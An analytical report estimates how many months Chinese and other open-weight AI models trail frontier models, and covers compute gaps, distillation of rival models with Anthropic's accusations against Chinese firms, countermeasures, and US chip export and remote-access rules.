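MiniMax and Z.ai still pay for much of their own research, but the best Chinese models have arrived only months after the American models they match. Analysts measure this lag by scoring the follower's model on a test, finding the first frontier model that scored at least as high, and counting the days between the two releases.

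On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives its score as 337 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September. By December the frontier score was 368, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2.

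Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. If a developer releases a model every six months and is two months behind at each release, its lag runs from two months to eight and averages five. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. In this example, a one-year interval would raise the average lag to eight months, even if each new model were still only two months behind at release.

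The usual figures also cover only the best follower. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and surely has more chips than Moonshot, so a shortage of compute probably doesn't explain its longer lag. Amazon may have put less effort into an open model.

### Why the measurements disagree

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and its lag could be anywhere from zero to six months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. On Raschka's index, it was 95 days behind when its weights were released. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, with six as the best guess, and suspected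 that it did better on benchmarks than in practice. A joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

Averages over several models vary less. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points. The same eight-point gap can also be read as more than eight months, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by eight points and OpenAI released them that far apart.

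The extra month between the two averages means little, because each model's score is uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. But Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of the range, the model would have been more than eight months behind, and at the top it would have been level with the frontier. The lag is probably less uncertain than this, since an error in the scale would shift the other models' scores too.

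The choice of tests makes a larger difference. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it performed like American models about two months older. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on nine benchmarks that CAISI had chosen before seeing any results, and found it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

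p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting this formula to all the results puts every model on one scale, where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds on any given task. The two models scored almost the same on some tests, including three sets of competition mathematics, where V4 Pro got 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 96 to 100. The gap was much wider on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, where V4 Pro got 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 78.

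Public benchmarks can make a follower seem closer to the frontier than it is. Their questions and answers circulate on the web, and a developer who doesn't filter them out ends up training the model on them. Developers can also tune a model for the kinds of task that well-known benchmarks contain. To estimate how much this matters, an analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model crossing the same one. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart. In 2026 open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

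The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there lowers the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private tests, which may have helped its models. And all the tests that the analysts classed as reasoning were private, so part of the difference between private and public results may come from the subject. Still, CAISI's result for V4 Pro also supports a longer lag, and I think six months or more is a better estimate of the lag in general ability than three.

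The lag is best studied in cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model attacks step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks, where AISI had fewer tests and less confidence. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber, and six months behind overall.

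The narrower gap may not have lasted. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, assesses the next model, GLM-5.3, using a version of the ECI built from security tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares the same model with Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. The two findings may agree, because if Barry counts back from publication in mid-October, six months earlier is also April.

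Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Moonshot and its rivals had less reason to prepare for this test than for a well-known one.

Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the one before to match the closed model that began it. These findings can both be right, because the frontier keeps advancing after an era's first model. SemiAnalysis's finding also rests on only two comparisons between eras.

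### The gap in compute

Followers may trail by only a few months, but they spend far less on compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI finds an even wider gap for OpenAI. Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving customers, but the gap in research spending alone doesn't look any narrower. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 23 times what Z.ai spent in a year and 35 times what MiniMax did, though the periods don't match exactly.

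Training compute allows a comparison between individual models. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, which calls those for the two American models speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
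| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the compute. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given score tenfold each year, progress over that interval explains a threefold saving and leaves a factor of nearly four unexplained. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which used 86 times as much compute. That ratio is probably so large because Grok 4 used its compute poorly. Epoch AI considers it inefficient for its size.

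Two open models can differ greatly in training compute but only slightly in lag. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Raschka puts Llama 71 days behind at release. DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much compute as Llama and was 130 days behind, only about two months more.

### From a compute gap to a lag

How long a lag should a tenfold gap produce? Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and the follower has 1/R of it today. The frontier had the follower's present amount L years ago, when its own effective compute was smaller by a factor of g^L. So g^L = R, and

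L = ln R ÷ ln g

If effective compute grows by a factor of g = 12.6 a year (threefold from investment, threefold from methods and 1.4-fold from hardware), a tenfold gap predicts a lag of 0.91 years, or about 11 months. The formula can also be rearranged as R = g^L to estimate the gap in effective compute, R, from a measured lag of L years. A four-month lag implies a gap of 12.6^(1/3), or about 2.3-fold.

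The table does the same for other measurements. The last column uses g = 50, which is fivefold growth in raw compute multiplied by Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement in methods.

| Measurement | Lag in months | Implied gap if g = 12.6 | Implied gap if g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, October 2025 | 3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ECI, May 2026 | 4 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Cyber version of the ECI, October 2026 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
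| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 5.4 | 14 |
| Private benchmarks, middle of the range | 9 | 6.7 | 19 |

Whether followers do surprisingly well therefore depends on which lag and which growth rate are right. At the lower growth rate, the four-month lag means followers have made up a factor of more than four of the tenfold gap in compute. The lag on private benchmarks means they have made up a factor of only 1.5, which is well within the error of the estimates. At the higher growth rate, the lag on private benchmarks implies a 19-fold gap, so followers would be getting less out of each chip than the leaders do.

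Faster progress also means each month of lag is a larger gap. thezvi thought Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors but added that "the months are denser now". A four-month lag is a gap of 2.3 at the slower growth rate and 3.7 at the faster one.

The formula, like the published lags, measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The time the follower needs to reach today's frontier depends on how fast its own effective compute grows. The two intervals are equal if the follower's effective compute grows at the same rate as the frontier's, but published lags understate the time needed by any follower that is falling further behind in compute. The fixed-budget developer in the earlier worked example, 27 times behind after three years, would have a measured lag of only 1.3 years but would need 2.3 years to reach the frontier's current level.

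### What could make up the difference

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, is the leading candidate to explain the part of the gap that the four-month lag does not. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several, which could account for most or all of that part.

Epoch AI is more sceptical about how much copied methods help followers, since ideas and researchers also move from followers to leaders. It cites a study of companies in general, which found that a company's market value rises by 2 or 3 per cent when others working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. Market value is hard to compare with training efficiency, but a gain of that size doesn't suggest that copying could replace nine-tenths of a company's chips. Copying also takes time, because a follower who understood a new method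 on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

Leaders use some of their extra compute to serve far more customers and run more experiments, rather than to train the models that define the lag. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released 29 months earlier. If frontier training runs grow more slowly than frontier budgets, a tenfold gap in spending exaggerates the gap between the models. Chinese developers can also rent or smuggle chips that estimates of their compute may miss.

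The true lag may also be longer than measured, because leading companies have models they have not released. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so he excludes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users. On his index, the frontier first reached Ergo's score in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5. If Mythos Preview could have scored as well in April, Ergo was about eight months behind what Anthropic already had, rather than six. Followers also finish their models before releasing them, so only the leaders' extra delay adds to the lag. Two extra months would turn a four-month lag into six and raise the implied gap from 2.3 to 3.5, leaving less to be explained by distillation.

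### Two explanations for a steady lag

Epoch AI describes the lag of open models as roughly constant, and guesses that this is because the overall gap in compute hasn't changed much. The formula supports that explanation, since a constant R and a constant g give a constant lag. But the lag would also be constant if every important idea took about four months to leak out and for others to build into a model, and followers had enough chips to use it. The lag would then be about four months whatever R was.

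If compute determines the lag, doubling the compute gap R adds ln 2 ÷ ln 12.6 years to it, or a little over three months. If leaks determine the lag, doubling R adds nothing until the follower has too few chips to use what it learns from them.

DeepSeek's training runs provide an imperfect test. V3.2 took only about 24 per cent more compute than V3 had a year earlier. If the frontier's training compute had grown fivefold in that year, R would have quadrupled and DeepSeek's lag should have lengthened by more than six months. But the average lag of open models on the ECI barely changed between the autumn of 2025 and the following spring. This favours leaks, including distillation, but only slightly. GPT-5's modest training compute suggests that training compute for the best closed models wasn't growing fivefold a year either, in which case R rose far less.

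On either explanation, a short lag is poor evidence that a follower could lead, since a leader has nobody to copy.

The compute gap may now be changing enough to affect the lag. Epoch AI expected American data-centre construction and US export controls to widen the gap in the near term, and quoted Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. The Business Times reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said that new US limits on computing power abroad, in force since 19 November, could push the launch into 2027. Z.ai may therefore lose access to chips and to stronger models' answers at about the same time, so we could not tell from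 a longer lag which loss had mattered more.

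## Distillation: how far a stronger model's answers can replace compute

To distil a stronger model (the "teacher"), a developer sends it many questions and tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own weaker model (the "student") to write similar ones. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work or write new tasks for it to practise on.

In the original 2015 method, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Paid interfaces don't expose enough information for this, so a company distilling a rival's model has to train the student on the text alone. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo 3 models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that today's version is better described as synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model.

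Distillation reduces a developer's need for both compute and knowledge, but it requires access to another company's finished model, the teacher. The student's developer still needs some chips, but far fewer than it would need to discover the same skills by experiment, and it doesn't need to know how the other company trained the teacher. The teacher's owner can, however, withdraw access. Lambert calls distillation a "shortcut to more compute" because a company that can't get enough chips can buy answers that someone else's chips produce.

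Distillation takes little compute because a worked solution contains a lot of information. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and often learns only whether each final answer was right, while a student model that imitates a good solution learns from every step. Alibaba distils its own large models into small ones, and its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits this with greatly reducing the compute needed to train them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes that report's comparison of the two methods, in which distillation brought a small model to 74.4 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, in 1,800 chip-hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920. Alibaba could see its teacher model's output probabilities, so a company that has only the text of a rival's answers would probably save less.

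### Three ways to offset a tenfold gap

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. The company could invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy their methods, or train on answers from their models (distillation). Only invention could put it ahead. Copying and distillation help it catch up, which gives it a better chance of overtaking the leaders with one good idea.

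Epoch AI's test is whether a method helps the poorer company more than the richer one. In symbols:

remaining gap = 10 × (leader's saving ÷ follower's saving)

If a new design lets both companies reach a given quality with a third of the compute, the gap between them is still tenfold. If a method cuts the compute the follower needs to a quarter but doesn't change what the leader needs, the gap falls to 2.5-fold.

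Invention probably doesn't help followers catch up, since the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Copying helps followers only a little more, because leaders can copy them too. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company, but many others have left universities for the leading companies.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has no stronger rival to learn from. Leading companies also benefit, by distilling their own largest models. Lambert credits distillation from Claude Opus for much of the success of one version of Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet, which outperformed Opus for a time. The leader gets a cheaper product, but only after paying to train the larger model.

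### Small students learn mathematics better than science

DeepSeek ran the clearest public experiment. It trained existing smaller models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on R1's answers and released them along with R1. Epoch AI puts the training data at about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. The table shows the results on AIME, MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

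| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

One pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the largest student, by the 6 × N × D rule. That is a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. The pass would cost around $1,700 at $2 per chip-hour, with chips running at a quarter of peak speed. But Alibaba had already trained the student on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Distillation added the ability to reason at length, and would have been of little use without that expensive earlier training.

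Reinforcement learning alone did much less for the same student. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent from distillation. On DeepSeek's much larger V3, reinforcement learning had raised the score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This took more than 5 million attempted solutions, 512 in each of 10,400 training steps, while the student got most of the benefit from 800,000 finished examples.

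*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation. It compared a 7-billion-parameter model with two versions of it, one distilled from R1 and one trained by reinforcement learning, and gave each up to 256 attempts at a problem. The distilled version could solve problems that the original could not, apparently because it had picked up new patterns of reasoning from R1. The version trained by reinforcement learning could solve only what the original could already solve given enough attempts.

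How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI compared the students with ordinary models and found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for GPQA. The 7-billion-parameter student came within five points of R1 on MATH but fell 22 points short on GPQA. A limited set of techniques is enough to solve many MATH problems, and the strongest models already score near the maximum. GPQA requires wide scientific knowledge. Models acquire most of that knowledge from their original training text, and small models can store less of it.

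Distilling a single skill into a model can also damage its other skills. *ReAD* (2026) found that as the number of training tokens grew, additional tokens improved the target skill less and the harm to some other skills increased.

### The saving on broader tests

For general ability, Epoch AI had to rely on looser comparisons. One compares Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained partly by distillation, using a sixth as many training tokens. Epoch AI says that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, but the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) claims only that it narrowed the gap. An updated version with more reinforcement learning scored 78 per cent on AIME 2025 to Qwen3's 71, but 58 per cent on GPQA to Qwen3's 67.

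Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because the team also improved its data and training methods. The saving would be smaller still if it counted all the compute. The training run took 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips about 56 days, or 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Lambert says that the team also used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer, along with cloud credits, to generate synthetic data. Producing the data may well have taken more computing than training the model, though the hours aren't exactly comparable because the chips differed. When a company buys a rival's answers, the rival's chips do the computing needed to generate them.

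The other comparison is between OpenAI's full-size models and the "mini" versions it distils from them. Judging by their speed, the mini models may have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially tests of factual recall.

Epoch AI guesses from these comparisons that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. The formula from the previous section shows how much such a saving would shorten the lag. The last two columns use the slower and faster growth rates of the frontier's effective compute.

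| Saving from distillation | Remaining gap | Lag at 12.6-fold growth a year | Lag at 50-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 months | 7 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 | 6 months | 4 months |
| Fivefold | 2 | 3 months | 2 months |

These lags are close to those that analysts have measured, so the guess is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Olmo 3 saved training tokens and the mini models saved parameters, and neither saving converts directly into compute. The pattern on MATH and GPQA also suggests that distillation raises scores on popular tests more than it raises general ability, which may be one reason open models trail by longer on private benchmarks. A threefold saving is probably a safer estimate than fivefold for broad ability, though the saving for a narrow skill could be far more than tenfold.

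Distillation is less useful to developers who can train only small models, such as some universities and hobbyists. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Moonshot and Z.ai train very large models, which can acquire much more of a teacher's abilities.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and forbids customers to use it for distillation. It later made two larger accusations against Alibaba.

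| Company accused | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
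| Alibaba | June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | Training data for its Qwen models |

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

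The June figure comes from a letter to American senators that Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports the September figure, which covers May to July and overlaps with the period in the letter. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total for the five campaigns in Anthropic's September report at nearly 200 million exchanges. According to that report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of the distillation cases involved a model from Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos.

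*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, points out that outsiders have not verified these counts. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls against China. Its February statement includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. SCSP notes that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about chips. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back Chinese models.

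ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was not among the companies Anthropic accused. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If so, at least one well-informed competitor considered distillation quite valuable.

### Whether the answers made much difference

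In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of development at six Chinese companies, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.ai. But the advisory gives no measurement of how much compute the companies saved. It also lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, which can't be right as written, because both came out more than five months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

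Lambert argued in February that people were overstating the role of distillation. If each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thinks that is enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But he considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Adding a teacher model's answers to the training data can also make the student model worse in unexpected ways, so using them well takes research.

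His stronger argument concerns reinforcement learning. The best models now need a lot of it, and the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's answers can't replace them. Distillation can give a student a good start and supply tasks or grades, but the follower still needs the chips and software to run the training. DeepSeek's paper similarly concludes that going beyond the teacher may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

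The token counts are less reassuring than Lambert suggests. On his assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges held 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not much less than the 4 billion used to turn Qwen models into capable reasoners. DeepSeek probably gained little because it already had a strong reasoning model, but a newcomer could have gained a lot from the same data. Lambert also wrote before the September accusation against Alibaba. At the same length per exchange, 151 million exchanges would hold at least 1.5 trillion tokens, over a quarter of the text in Olmo 3's initial training. The amount of useful text may be much smaller, since some of the traffic may have been ordinary use of Claude for programming.

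Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because extracting answers on this scale takes advanced chips, but training on the answers takes few. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, one pass over 100 billion tokens requires about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of one per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Chips matter much more for building the base model and for reinforcement learning. A chip shortage would therefore limit what a follower could do with a rival's answers, but would do little to stop it from collecting them.

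### Countermeasures

Developers first tried to hide the text most useful to distillers. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but accused DeepSeek of extracting it anyway. Google later hid the reasoning of its Gemini models too, which Lambert thinks was probably a response to distillation. In February Anthropic described checking identities more strictly, sharing information with other companies, and using software to look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. The security agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful.

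These measures appear to have become much more effective during 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data from Claude. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic can't count what it fails to detect, so the real reduction may be smaller. But people familiar with the Chinese companies told The Business Times that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Chinese development, including work on Z.ai's GLM-5.5. If losing access did slow a large developer, distillation was saving it more than Lambert's account implies.

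Blocking accounts doesn't fully stop distillation. Resellers can disguise who is using a model, and Martindale notes that developers can buy records of other people's conversations with it, which the model's owner can hardly prevent. A leading company can go further and offer its best model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it then loses sales.

Even a 99 per cent cut in Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would leave 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models. But those examples contained R1's full reasoning, and Anthropic now withholds most of Claude's reasoning.

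## How access to compute is limited: the rules in force and the technical proposals

Anthropic can withhold Claude's reasoning on its own authority, but only a government can keep chips from a whole country's developers. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute governable. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse to supply chips. It is quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical threshold that an inspector can check. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with very few firms designing advanced chips, building the machines that print them or running the factories.

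They describe three uses for these properties. Visibility means knowing who is developing what, for instance because cloud companies report very large training runs. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, through subsidies or restrictions. Enforcement means stopping people who break the rules, possibly through the chips themselves. Export controls mostly serve allocation and provide little visibility. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls rely on someone being able to check where a chip is and who uses it after the sale, but provide no way to do so.

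The argument applies only to large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. They accept that a specialised model trained with little compute could still be dangerous. A biological model trained with as much compute as AlphaFold 2, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 took, would fall below every threshold discussed here.

### American rules from 2022 to 2026

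| Date | Measure | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First AI chip controls | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Revised controls | More types of chip, and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Chips worldwide, and the weights of the most advanced closed models |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review | Chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, for China |
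| May 2026 | Guidance | Confirmed the 2023 rule on subsidiaries abroad |
| June 2026 | Order to Anthropic | Foreign access to its two most advanced models |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, and chips for five more countries |

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since the 2023 revision, exporters have needed a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones.

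The 2022 rule had covered only powerful chips that also exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800, which computes as fast as an H100 but has slower links, and sold it in China until the revision removed the link-speed test. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule went much further, setting new export controls on both chips and the weights of certain closed models. The official text is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule sorted countries into tiers. It shut out China and others in the lowest tier, and aimed to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10^26 FLOP.

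According to Tom's Hardware, the limit for unverified buyers in the middle tier was 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if the country's government reached an agreement with Washington. If those 50,000 chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, one training run using all of them would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The limit would therefore have kept a country's training runs below 10^26 FLOP only if the chips were divided among many buyers.

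In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft replacement that would have required buyers to get prior approval for more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the draft later disappeared from the government's tracking website without explanation.

By then the department had loosened the rules for China itself. Its default had been to refuse licences to export chips like the H200 there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. It must also ship China no more than half as much of each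 product as it ships to American customers, and have an independent American laboratory test a sample. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that this rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, which together would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year. But the rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a company in Shanghai had a better chance of getting H200s for its headquarters than for its Malaysian subsidiary.

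Some exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence for such a subsidiary. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it into a new worldwide licensing system, which the Commerce Department then declined to enforce. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese companies had used this opening to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the 2023 requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States, but it did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

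### The remote-access rule of November 2026

None of these measures stopped a Chinese company from renting chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to January 2009, when the bureau advised that providing computing power over a network did not fall under export rules. The bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014, long before anyone trained large language models.

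Congress was the first to try to close the gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that this bill or a similar one would probably go forward. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by early December, when Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) listed it in *No Red Flags* as upcoming legislation, along with another bill, MATCH.

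The administration issued a rule without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. It took effect on 19 November.

The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs works by controlling the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

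Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- Data centres count as one if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- An operator that bought chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese companies may need a licence for the change of use.
- Building an American chip into a foreign-made server does not exempt it.
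- Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

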